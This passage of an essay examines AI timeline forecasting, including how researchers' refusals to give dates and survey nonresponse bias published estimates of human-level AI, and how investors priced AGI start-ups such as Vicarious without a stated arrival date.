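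But refusing to give a date does little to protect a researcher from being quoted. Andrew Ng gave no date when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and people were still repeating the line years later. Russell kept giving estimates despite the Telegraph story. He printed his 80-year estimate in the book, and he told the NZ Herald that superintelligent machines would come in "my kid's lifetime" while admitting that he was probably wrong. He seems to have become more careful about where he answers, which is sensible. Fear of headlines can explain why someone keeps an estimate private, but it is no reason to think a reasonable estimate is impossible.

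### What would count as human-level?

In 2011 and 2012 Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, asked a varied group of researchers and other thinkers the same questions about AI. He asked by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. Hector Levesque, who works on how machines represent knowledge, said he had no idea. David Plaisted, a computer scientist, said he didn't know either, and that human-level AI always seems to come later than people think.

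Peter Bentley of University College London objected to the question because he thought "human-level intelligence" was a largely meaningless phrase. Every living species, he argued, has been evolving for equally long and solves the problems of its own niche very well. Computers already beat people at arithmetic but did very badly at most of what people do well, so the answer depended on how you defined and measured intelligence.

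Nilsson, one of the field's founding researchers and its historian, had a similar complaint. He thought Kruel should break the question up, because intelligence has many parts and machines were already ahead on some of them. He replaced it with a question he could answer, which was when AI would be able to do about 80% of the jobs people do, at least as well as they do them. He gave 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. He had proposed this "employment test" some years earlier as a replacement for the Turing test.

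Nilsson's version leaves open whether a job with one worker counts as much as a job with a million, and the list of human jobs will change as machines take some over. These gaps could easily shift the dates by years, but a reader who knows what he meant can at least argue about them.

Russell's version of the objection is that he expects machines to pass people in one area after another, with superhuman research systems, agile robots and corporate planners arriving well before a completely general system. Muehlhauser notes that if human level is defined by jobs, a machine that reaches it in the last occupation on the list will probably be vastly better than people at most of the others. To an observer, the machine might never have seemed to be at human level.

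Russell himself argues that a vague threshold can still matter, which limits his own reason for refusing to give a date. The writer Kevin Kelly had argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. In a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's argument, people would then not be smarter than chimpanzees, yet the difference in intelligence still has consequences for chimpanzees. If that difference is clear enough to matter, the arrival of machines smarter than people is clear enough to forecast, at least to within a decade or so.

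### The cost of being wrong

Very few researchers have said that they kept quiet about dates to protect a career or a company. Their remarks about incentives often describe the opposite pressure. In 1982 Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, recalled that when funding was scarce, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". A laboratory that needs money has a motive to promise results soon. But researchers also had a motive not to sound wild, because, as McDermott wrote in 1976, the field was always on the border of respectability and therefore of "crackpottery". A bold date could help win a grant or damage a reputation, depending on the audience.

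Nothing Hinton said when he left Google in 2023 suggests that the company had stopped him from giving a date, though he is sometimes cited as an example of corporate silence. According to Fortune, he left to free himself from constraints that might have limited his ability to warn the public about AI's dangers.

Other people have been more willing to suggest motives. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. It describes an experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were waiting. Students who were alone acted 75% of the time, but they were much less likely to act when others in the room stayed calm. Yudkowsky argued that people in a group are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable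 to leave. He thought something similar kept people from reacting to AGI. The experiment shows that the fear exists, but we can't infer from it whether a particular researcher who said "I don't know" was afraid or simply didn't know.

Russell guessed at motives too. When a panel of AI researchers wrote that superhuman robots were probably not even possible, he suspected tribalism, an instinct to defend the field against what felt like an attack. But he was guessing about people who denied the possibility, and most of those who refused to give a date accepted that possibility.

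Some people may also have deliberately kept their short timelines private. A commenter on the forum post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls attending a private talk in 2018 by about two people close to the Open Philanthropy Project. According to the commenter, the speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared that openness would draw others into building AI without persuading them that it was risky. The commenter was writing years later and does not name the speakers.

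Most of Martin Ford's interviewees had a year in mind but would give it to him only anonymously. This is the best evidence that the consequences of naming a date publicly mattered to them.

### From "nobody knows" to "no number"

Someone who has no idea of the year can still think some periods more likely than others. Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project needed to estimate such odds in 2016 to decide whether risks from AI should be one of its priorities. He wrote that there was no solid basis for estimating them and that the only defensible position was very high uncertainty, but he still put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more.

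He used "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A machine could do that with a fairly small number of superhuman abilities, so this is a less demanding standard than human-level AI. He saw a real possibility that deep learning, plus perhaps one to three more breakthroughs of the same scope, would be enough, and he found nothing in AI research or neuroscience to rule that out.

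Someone who thought transformative AI equally likely to arrive in any of the next 200 years would give it a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20. Anyone who says the chance is far lower needs a reason beyond not knowing the date, for instance that a particular obstacle will take longer than 20 years to overcome.

But ignorance alone can't justify the 200 years either. An even spread over 2,000 years puts only 1% on the first 20, and ignorance gives no reason to choose one spread over another. Karnofsky accepted a version of this point. He rejected the argument that a probability must be substantial because nobody can prove it is tiny, and said that his 10% rested on a year of investigation. Readers could not check much of that investigation, because it consisted of undocumented conversations with technical advisers, including his friends Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. In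 *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Matthews later looked back at early believers in AI and wrote that Olah's decision to bet his career on the technology turned out better than Matthews could have imagined. That is evidence that Karnofsky chose his advisers well, but it can't show that 10% was a better figure than 5% or 40%.

Yudkowsky's essay disputes a different inference, from "nobody knows when" to "so it must be far off". Some people held that AGI was too distant for anyone to do useful work on it yet. Yudkowsky replied that even the scientists closest to a new technology have often thought it was decades away five years before it arrived. If so, AGI would feel far off to researchers whether or not it was, and the feeling is weak evidence of the actual distance. In a MetaFilter discussion with the same title, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*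 (2017), one reader objected that AI had had the opposite problem, because people had been saying it was ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive.

Both are right about some cases, but neither says how often each kind of error happens. Being right about some cases is enough for Yudkowsky's narrower conclusion, which requires only that AGI might be close. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes him as saying that people can either act despite not knowing, or wait and, at best, act too late to help much.

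Russell makes a similar case with an asteroid. If astronomers found one on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could know in advance how long a defence would take. Unlike the asteroid, AI has no known arrival date. But people can still decide whether to act by judging whether the time left might be shorter than the time needed to prepare, which doesn't require naming a year.

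The AI researcher Oren Etzioni suggested watching for "canaries" instead of naming a date. These are warning signs that would appear well before AGI. A critic in the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* replied that this works only if there is enough time between the warnings and AGI. Etzioni's plan doesn't require a date for AGI, but it does require an estimate of that time, which is just as hard to know.

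The most serious objection to publishing a number is that it makes a guess look like a measurement. Muehlhauser suspects that people with no idea when a technology will come tend to say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems implausible and anything later seems overconfident. Judging by eye, he thought the typical forecast of human-level AI had been moving back by about a year every year, as you would expect if people were answering from habit rather than evidence. Answers to the 2023 survey also shifted with the form of the question, which suggests that many of them were not very firm.

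There is also little evidence that anyone is good at long-range forecasting. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much. The forecasts were often too vague to judge, and forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Karnofsky also looked for systematic evidence on futurists and mostly found that their record is hard to judge, as he wrote on his blog Cold Takes.

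The poor track record of forecasts is a reason to avoid giving dates with decimal places or treating 2047 as meaningfully different from 2050. It is just as much a reason to avoid a confident "far off", which rests on the same record. Words aren't a safe way to express uncertainty either, as Russell found when "the lifetime of my children" became "the near future" within hours. Vague forecasts are also partly why the track record is so hard to assess.

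Karnofsky's wording seems about right given what anyone knew in 2016. He gave a chance of at least 10%, called it fairly stable, and added that he was quite confident the true figure was at least 1%. The gap between those two numbers shows how uncertain the estimate was. Critics could also hold him to it. Years later, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* accused Open Philanthropy of having had bad timelines that controlled where its money went.

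## How missing answers distort forecasts

When some researchers decline to name a date, readers tend to average the dates that others published. That average represents the whole group only if those who answered expected human-level AI at about the same time as those who declined. If the two groups differ systematically, selection bias distorts the average, and a short formula gives the size of the error.

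### A formula for the bias

Let *t* be the number of years that a researcher expects to wait for human-level AI, and let *r* be the probability that someone who expects *t* years gives a public answer. People count towards the published average in proportion to *r*, so the published mean is E[*t r*] / E[*r*], where E stands for the average over the whole field, including its silent members. The covariance of *t* and *r* equals E[*t r*] − E[*t*]E[*r*], and it is negative when people with longer timelines answer less often. Combining the two expressions gives:

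published mean = E[*t*] + Cov(*t*, *r*) / E[*r*]

E[*t*] is the figure readers want, and the rest is bias.

In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, half expect 20 years and answer 60% of the time, which produces 30 answers. The other half expect 60 years and answer 20% of the time, which produces 10. The true mean is 40 years, but the mean of the published answers is (30 × 20 + 10 × 60) / 40 = 30 years. The formula gives the same bias. The average of *r* is 0.4 and the average of *t r* is 12, so the covariance is 12 − 40 × 0.4 = −4, and the bias is −4 / 0.4 = −10 years. The median is distorted more, because three-quarters of the published answers are 20 years. The published median is therefore 20, although the field is evenly split between 20 and 60.

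A low response rate doesn't cause this distortion by itself. The published mean would still be 30 if the two halves answered 6% and 2% of the time, but it would be 40 if both answered 5% of the time, apart from random error due to the small sample. A high response rate helps because it leaves fewer missing answers that could differ from the published ones.

Missing answers can also make a field look more certain than it is. For example, every researcher's median might be 40 years, but half of them might be 80% sure that the wait will be between 30 and 50 years, while the other half would need a range of 10 to 150 years to be as sure. If only the confident half publish, the published median will match the whole field's, but the published range will be far too narrow. Readers would see about a 10% chance of human-level AI within 30 years, when half the field would have put it much higher. A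 collection of dates leaves out researchers like Bengio, who said it could be ten years or 100 and then declined to guess.

Grace and colleagues worried that researchers with strong views might be more likely to fill in a survey. If those views lie at both extremes, the published dates will be more scattered than the whole field's, though their mean may be about right. We can't tell from the formula whether the dates published in the 2010s were too scattered or too close together.

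### Kruel's 37 interviews and Ford's 23

Two sets of interviews show how many people decline to answer when asked directly. In one, Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 people in 2011 and 2012, and 20 of them gave a full set of numbers, according to *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) by AI Impacts, a research project on when human-level AI will arrive and what it will do. Kruel asked when machines would be roughly as good as people, "or better, perhaps unevenly", at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. The median answers were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%.

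About half of the 20 interviewees who answered in full put the 50% date at 2035 or earlier. Another 17 didn't answer in full, though seven of them said enough for a separate dataset of predictions. The share of all 37 interviewees expecting 2035 or earlier would be 27% if those 17 all privately expected a later date, and 73% if none of them did. David Plaisted, one of the 17, remarked that human-level AI always seems to come later than people think, which suggests that he, at least, leaned toward a later date.

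The median forecast depends on whom Kruel chose to ask as well as on who answered. Of the 27 people who said enough to be included in the dataset, AI Impacts classes ten as AGI researchers, meaning they worked directly on general intelligence. Müller and Bostrom describe such researchers as a small minority of the field at the time. Even if all 37 people had answered, the median would have given this minority far more weight than its share of the field.

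Martin Ford did better at getting answers in 2018, mainly because he offered anonymity. Of his 23 interviewees, 18 gave a year for a 50% chance of human-level AI, 16 of them anonymously, and the average was 2099. If the five who refused had all expected a wait of 20 years, the average for the whole group would have been about 2086, and if they had all expected 200 years, it would have been about 2125. The missing answers therefore make the group's average quite uncertain, but it falls well after the 2030s in either case.

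Only Kurzweil and Brooks let Ford name them, and they gave the earliest and latest of the 18 answers, 2029 and 2200. Anyone who relied on named answers would have seen a field split between "very soon" and "in two centuries", with nobody in between. Grace and colleagues feared this pattern, in which people with strong views are more willing to speak. Two people are a small sample, but their answers suggest that the published debate of the 2010s looked more polarised than the private one.

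Ford's average is more than 60 years later than Kruel's median, even though AI had advanced a great deal between the two sets of interviews. Kruel set an easier target by asking about four subjects, at which machines might do unevenly well, and distant years affect an average more than a median. The two men also chose different people, so the gap is weak evidence of how opinion had changed.

### Why published predictions cluster 15 to 25 years ahead

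In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed AI predictions that MIRI had collected. They found 95 statements that gave a timeline, and over a third of these put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the statement. Müller and Bostrom, citing later work by Armstrong, Sotala and a colleague, warn that predictions tend to fall about 25 years ahead, no matter when people are asked.

Selective silence could also produce the cluster of predictions around 20 years, though people usually explain it as a habit of mind. A researcher who expects human-level AI in 20 years has a reason to write about it, because readers will live to see it, while one who expects it in 150 years has little to write about. New 20-year predictions could therefore appear every decade even if no researcher changed their mind, as more of them came within 20 years of the date they privately expected.

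Separating the two explanations requires questioning the same people twice. *Forecasting AI Progress* did this in 2019 by writing again to all 352 people who had answered Grace's 2016 survey, and it could match 49 of the replies to the earlier answers. In 2016 these 49 people had together given a 50% chance of HLMI by 2062, and a little over three years later they gave 2076. The shift is not statistically significant in so small a group. If it is more than chance, individuals do push their dates back, and by more years than have passed. But their expected wait rose from 46 years to 57, and both figures are well above 25.

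AI Impacts has argued that people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a prediction, and estimated that this makes the median public prediction differ from the median survey answer by less than a decade. It also described a bias that no survey of researchers can remove. People who think AI is achievable soon are more likely to become AI researchers, and even more likely to work on AGI. Müller and Bostrom's results fit this, with a median forecast of 2040 among people they reached through AGI conferences and 2050 among the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. But the AGI researchers might have known something the others didn't, and it isn't possible to tell from the medians whether insight or optimism explains the difference.

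Armstrong and Sotala's collection has limits that more data of the same kind wouldn't fix. It mixes dates that people volunteered with dates they gave when an interviewer asked, since MIRI's dataset also includes 27 of Kruel's interviewees. Many of the remarks were loosely worded, and someone had to convert each into a single year. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, but a list of predictions leaves out researchers who declined to make one, so nobody can work out *r* from it, however long it is.

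### Early surveys and the people who ignored them

Survey organisers know how many people they asked, so they can at least count the missing answers. Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 (31%) replied.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median year for 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
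| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |

AGI attendees were the group most likely to respond, and they also had the earliest median. They received 20% of the invitations but supplied 42% of the answers, and their median, 2040, is also the median for the whole poll. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences in the first two rows, so the attendees knew who was asking.

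We can correct this part of the bias by weighting each group by its invitations instead of its replies, which moves the mean for a 50% chance from 2081 to about 2087. We can't correct the median exactly from Müller and Bostrom's tables, but it would probably be in the later 2040s, because three of the four groups, with 80% of the invitations, had medians between 2048 and 2050.

Leaving out the 28 people who ticked "never" at the 90% level also made the published median date, 2075, too early. Counting them moves the median from the 50th to the 60th percentile of the dates the other respondents gave, which can't be earlier than 2075.

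Reweighting the groups doesn't correct for differences between respondents and non-respondents within a group. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s and a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to take part. He wrote that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". If many people felt as he did, skeptics were missing from every row of the table. Müller and Bostrom therefore picked 28 non-respondents at random and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from the philosophy conference expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents were skeptics, but they admitted that the sample was tiny. The check could also miss the most determined skeptics, since someone as opposed to the survey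 as Dreyfus would ignore the second email too.

People had less reason to abstain from an older vote, held in 2006 at a Dartmouth College conference for the field's 50th anniversary. The audience answered on the spot with wireless voting devices, and Müller and Bostrom later obtained the unpublished results. Of 123 voters, 41% thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Pressing a button takes a skeptic almost no effort, so these results may be closer to what a room full of AI people thought. But simulating "every other aspect" of intelligence is a much higher standard than being able to do most professions, and some people still skipped questions, since a related one about the brain drew only 89 votes.

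Oren Etzioni thought Müller and Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In 2016 he asked the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence, and 80 of 193 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. He combined the last two options and reported that 92.5% placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

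Etzioni's results are close to those of the earlier poll. Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors gave a median of 2050 for a lower target than superintelligence, 37 years away when they answered. Most of them could have ticked "more than 25 years" on Etzioni's form without changing their minds. Etzioni's response rate of 41% was good, but his wording lost most of the detail in his respondents' views, because a researcher who expected superintelligence in 2045 and one who expected it in 2500 would have given the same answer.

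### What a 21% response rate allows

Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey had a cleaner design. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, so invitations did not depend on friendship or fame. They left the topic out of the email, whereas Müller and Bostrom had named Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence in their letter. The survey took 12 minutes, and respondents received a small reward. Of those invited, 352 (21%) responded. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45.

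Suppose half of the 352 respondents held some view, such as that HLMI will arrive before 2061. Then 176 people held it, 176 didn't, and the other 1,282 didn't answer. If none of those 1,282 held the view, its share of the whole group was 176 / 1,634, or 11%. If all of them held it, the share was 1,458 / 1,634, or 89%. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

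Both ends of the range require 1,282 researchers to agree with one another, which is unlikely. It is more useful to estimate the effect of unequal response rates. The odds of an early date among respondents equal the odds in the whole group multiplied by the ratio of the response rates. If people with early dates were 1.5 times as likely to answer as the others, an even split among respondents would mean that 40% of the whole group held early dates. The figure would be 33% if they were twice as likely to answer, 25% if they were three times as likely, and 10% if they were nine times as likely.

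Response rates can differ between groups by a factor of about two. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, AGI conference attendees were 2.2 times as likely to reply as the most-cited authors. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a smaller difference in 2018, but it is weak evidence until an inconsistency in their paper is resolved. The paper reports completion rates of 50.6% for attendees of a conference on human-level AI, who gave earlier dates with less uncertainty, and 37.5% for attendees of two mainstream conferences. The invitation counts in the same paper, 120 and 286, imply rates of 37.5% and 41.6% instead. The counts are probably wrong, since the published rates would be correct if the 406 invitations had split 89 to 317.

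A second survey offers some evidence that missing answers did not greatly distort the forecasts Grace and colleagues collected in 2016. A year later, Toby Walsh asked a broader range of specialists an almost identical question. His AI experts gave a median of 2061 and his roboticists 2065, close to the comparable figure of 2057 from Grace and colleagues. The two surveys probably would not have agreed so closely if missing answers had distorted either one much, unless the same kinds of people ignored both. Walsh also questioned 548 readers of an online article about a poker program, and they gave 2039.

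### Later rounds and the 2026 panel

Grace led further rounds in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 round appeared only in September 2026, about 21 months after the fieldwork. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, summarises it.

| Fieldwork | Source | Answers | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations |
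|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | *Forecasting AI Progress* | 524 (289 used) | 20% | 2060 | Not reported |
| 2022 | Grace and colleagues | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | Portfolio | 2,052 (1,580 used) | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2023 survey received almost eight times as many answers as the 2016 survey, and confidence intervals narrow as answers accumulate. But these intervals measure only sampling error among people willing to answer. The uncertainty about people who didn't answer grew, because the response rate fell. At a 10% response rate, if respondents split evenly between two answers, the share of all invited people who would give a particular one could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

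It is much more plausible that the 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 came from researchers changing their minds than from a change in who replied. Grace's team had widened the invitation from two publication venues to six, which might have brought in more optimists. But respondents from the original two venues held very similar opinions to the full 2023 sample, and the response rate had barely moved. OpenAI had also released ChatGPT between the surveys, which may have changed researchers' views.

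The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, avoids this problem by surveying the same panel every month. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and forecasters with strong records, known as "superforecasters". The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. AGI here meant AI that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

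Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median forecast was an 80% chance that most panelists will agree it has arrived by then. The assumption makes the dates look earlier, much as dropping "never" did. For example, someone who gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it arrives by then, gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Their 50% date is some years later.

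Panels also have missing answers, since a monthly commitment puts off more people than a 12-minute form does. Readers can also misread the results, because some of the questions ask what share of the panelists will eventually say that a scenario has come true. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* welcomed a correction of this mistake. The original report had presented 23% as the probability of rapid progress by 2030, but the average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say the world looked most like that scenario. A person could make that prediction and still be almost certain that the scenario won't happen.

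### What the bias checks can detect

Grace and colleagues compared their 2016 respondents with a random sample of 399 researchers who hadn't answered, and found only small differences in citation counts, seniority, gender and country of origin. But neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI, so a survey could match the field perfectly on both and still have badly biased dates.

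The best-documented bias in the series comes from regional differences in response rates. In 2016, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had taken it in North America expected it in 74. In 2023, people with Asian degrees were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the surveys' methods. They still expected HLMI earlier than others did, so their lower response rate makes the published date too late. If half of the invitees had Asian degrees and expected HLMI in 30 years, and everyone else expected it in 74, the true average would be 52 years and the published one about 55.5. Under these fairly generous assumptions, the bias makes the published date roughly three or four years too late.

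A more worrying possibility is that people stay away because of their views on AI. One reader commenting on Grace's (2024) *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum summary of the 2023 results, objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might never have opened a survey about its risks. Grace answers in the *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% answered each ordinary question they saw. If questions about AI's future had repelled a large group of skeptics, many more people would probably have quit partway through.

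Her strongest evidence concerns people who care about the subject. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought a great deal about when machines would surpass people. The published forecast, which averages everyone's probabilities, gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Even if everyone in that 7.6% had been certain of HLMI by then, the average among the other respondents would still have been 46%.

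Grace knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might be 10% of non-respondents, which she considers unlikely. Even if that figure were right and all of these people would have said "never", they would make up only 8.5% of everyone invited in 2023. If the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the whole field's 50% date would be the year in which the published forecast reaches about 55%. That forecast rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or two points a year. If it rose half as fast after 2047, the extra five points would take about five years.

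*Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey that let people skip questions. Of the 524 respondents, 214 left the relevant forecasts blank, though some may never have seen them because a technical error removed questions from part of the sample. The headline date is based on answers from 289 people, or 11% of those invited. Respondents also had less-cited work than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities.

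The same team's repeat survey in 2019 allows a rare direct check, because the team already had the 2016 answers of people who didn't reply the second time. By the team's method of averaging, the 2016 answers of all respondents gave a date of 2058. The 2016 answers of the 49 people whose 2019 replies the team could match gave 2062. With only 49 people, chance could easily produce a difference of about four years.

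The most important missing answers today may be those of researchers at the leading AI companies. These companies publish less and less at the conferences from which Grace's team draws its names, and Portfolio reports that the organisers think the companies' researchers are probably underrepresented. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from such companies and from universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more skeptical that AI progress would become explosive. People who doubt explosive progress also tend to expect HLMI later, and if that holds here, the 2042 date is too late. In 2012, critics suspected that the surveys were missing skeptics, but the people missing today are more likely to be those who expect AI soonest.

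### Silence compared with wording

Grace's surveys separate the effect of wording from the effect of nonresponse by randomly assigning respondents to either the question about every task or the one about every occupation. Both groups came from the same pool of willing people, with the same sorts of people missing, so nonresponse can't explain the difference between their answers, which was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

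Smaller changes of wording mattered too. In 2023, asking about fixed years instead of fixed probabilities doubled the expected wait. Researchers in the 2023 survey also estimated how much of the distance to human level their own area had covered since they joined it. Extrapolating from these indirect answers gives a median of 19 years, compared with 24 from the direct question about tasks and 93 from the one about occupations.

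As far as anyone has measured, wording accounts for several times as much of the spread between survey results as silence does. Reweighting Müller and Bostrom's groups moved the mean by six years, and the corrections for region and for principled refusals come to about three to five years each, in opposite directions. These measurements miss differences of opinion that don't show up in a person's degree, job or publication record, and the range of 10% to 90% shows how large the effect of those differences could be. Silence probably matters more for the signed statements of the 2010s than for surveys, because so few people made such statements.

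Readers often see only one of the two survey answers, so they miss a forecast that hundreds of researchers gave. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people have reported the date for tasks (2047) far more widely than the date for occupations (2116), and it combines the two into a single estimate.

Much of the disagreement remains after both corrections. Ford asked everyone he interviewed the same question, and the 18 who answered gave years from 2029 to 2200.

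## How investors funded companies that gave no date

An investor who buys shares in a company that hopes to build human-level AI has to agree on a price, even if the founders won't say when they expect to succeed. A date would help, because $1 billion in 2050 is worth much less today than $1 billion in 2030. But the shares can still have value without a date, and not having one can even make them worth more.

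### Discounting an unknown date

Suppose the company will be worth V when it succeeds, T years from now, and the investor could earn a return of *r* a year on something equally risky. The payoff is then worth V × exp(−*r*T) today. An investor who doesn't know T can average over the possible dates, with E again standing for the average:

present value = V × E[exp(−*r*T)]

Discounted continuously at 10% a year, a payoff V that is certain to arrive in 20 years is worth 0.135V today. If it is equally likely to arrive in 10 years or 30, it is worth the average of 0.368V and 0.050V, or about 0.21V. The mean wait is 20 years in both cases, but the company with the uncertain date is worth about 54% more. Arriving ten years early adds 0.23V, while arriving ten years late subtracts only 0.09V, because 20 years of discounting have already removed most of the value.

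The effect grows as the range widens. An investor who thought Bengio's ten years and 100 years equally likely would value the payoff at 0.18V, nearly all of it from the ten-year case. Discounting from the mean wait of 55 years would give 0.004V, 45 times too low. The chance of an early arrival therefore matters most to an investor. A founder who gives only an average or a median omits this chance, and one who refuses to answer leaves the investor to guess the whole distribution.

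### Spending, failure and the life of a fund

Suppose a company spends *c* a year on research until it succeeds at time T. If *r* is the discount rate and D is E[exp(−*r*T)], the expected present cost of the research is *c*(1 − D)/*r*. If success is worth V, the investment breaks even when VD equals that cost.

| When human-level AI arrives | Present value of payoff at 10% | Payoff needed to break even |
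|---|---|---|
| Certainly in 20 years | 0.135V | 64 times annual spending |
| In 10 or 30 years, equally likely | 0.209V | 38 times |
| In 10 or 100 years, equally likely | 0.184V | 44 times |
| 25% in 10 years, 25% in 30, 50% never | 0.104V | 86 times |

Spending doesn't cancel the benefit of an uncertain date, but it makes the company hard to finance. In the second row, the company has to fund either ten or 30 years of spending. If it raises enough for 15 years, it has a 50% chance of running out of money halfway through and having to ask for more from investors who have already seen the early date pass.

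In the last row, the payoff is zero if human-level AI never arrives. The row assumes that investors keep paying for ever, but they can stop. If V is $10 billion and the company spends $100 million a year, a commitment to pay for ever is worth about $150 million today. A plan to stop after ten years without success is worth about $290 million, because by then human-level AI probably isn't coming and most further spending would be wasted.

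Venture funds normally run for about ten years and then return the money to their backers. A company certain to need 20 years can't pay off in that time unless the fund sells its shares to someone else, but a company equally likely to need ten years or 30 has an even chance. A founder who privately expects to need 20 years therefore has a financial reason to say "nobody knows".

These calculations also use the same V no matter when the machine arrives or who builds it. Gwern argues in *Timing Technology* that forecasters are often right about what will be possible but almost always wrong about when, and that someone else usually makes the fortune. An investor could be right that human-level AI was possible and still lose the whole investment by backing a company that started too early.

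### Vicarious and its patient backers

Scott Phoenix, who founded Vicarious with Dileep George, said in the World Economic Forum's *How artificial intelligence is getting even smarter* (2015) that most venture capitalists fund start-ups for only 12 months at a time. He said Vicarious was fortunate to be able to look ten or more years ahead. According to ZDNet's *The ghost in the machine* (March 2016), Vicarious's first full product might not appear until 2031, and investors had put in $70 million anyway.

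Vicarious did give loose estimates of timing. Two years earlier, it had said it might need another five to ten years. An investor who relied on the first estimate would have been disappointed by the second.

Founders Fund, the venture firm run by Peter Thiel, backed Vicarious from its launch. Brian Singerman, a partner there, said that nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come and that the fund accepted this. The company's first investors were reportedly looking 15 years ahead. Such a long wait requires a large payout, because an investor who wants 25% a year needs about nine times the original stake back after ten years and 28 times after 15.

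Some of the other backers had less reason to worry about returns. Good Ventures (2012), a for-profit investment firm founded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, announced that it was leading a $15 million round in Vicarious. The firm planned to donate all its earnings to a foundation, whose president, Cari Tuna, said it was "essential that the right people bring this technology into the world". Someone with that aim might reasonably invest at a price that a pension fund would refuse. Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk also invested, and they were rich enough to wait a long time for a return.

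Even so, investors did not pay for all 15 years in advance. The company raised $15 million in 2012 and had raised $70 million in total by 2016. Phoenix later told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that it had announced about $130 million. Investors could stop at each new round, and in the example above that option accounts for about half of the investment's value.

They also hoped for something to sell along the way. Moskovitz expected even the "intermediate technologies" to be immensely useful. Phoenix told the consultancy Metis Strategy that the biggest value would come from AGI in the long term, and called the value created in the meantime the "exhaust" of the process. The industrial companies Samsung, ABB and Wipro had invested by 2016 and could use better software for robots and devices whether or not AGI ever arrived. Income from such products reduces *c* and gives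 a venture fund something to show a buyer. But building them also pulls engineers away from the original goal. Phoenix told ZDNet that products would be a side effect and would not drive the research. By the time he spoke to Knowledge at Wharton, he was planning pilot tests of a first product, software that would let robots do assembly and packaging.

It is hard to tell how much of this patience came from careful judgement. Aydin Senkut's firm, Felicis Ventures, had invested in Vicarious, but he had never seen its laboratory, whose location the founders kept secret. LeCun complained that the company published too little for anyone to check its claims. A long horizon makes such claims even harder to judge, since years can pass before investors can learn anything from a lack of results.

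### Changing the kind of company

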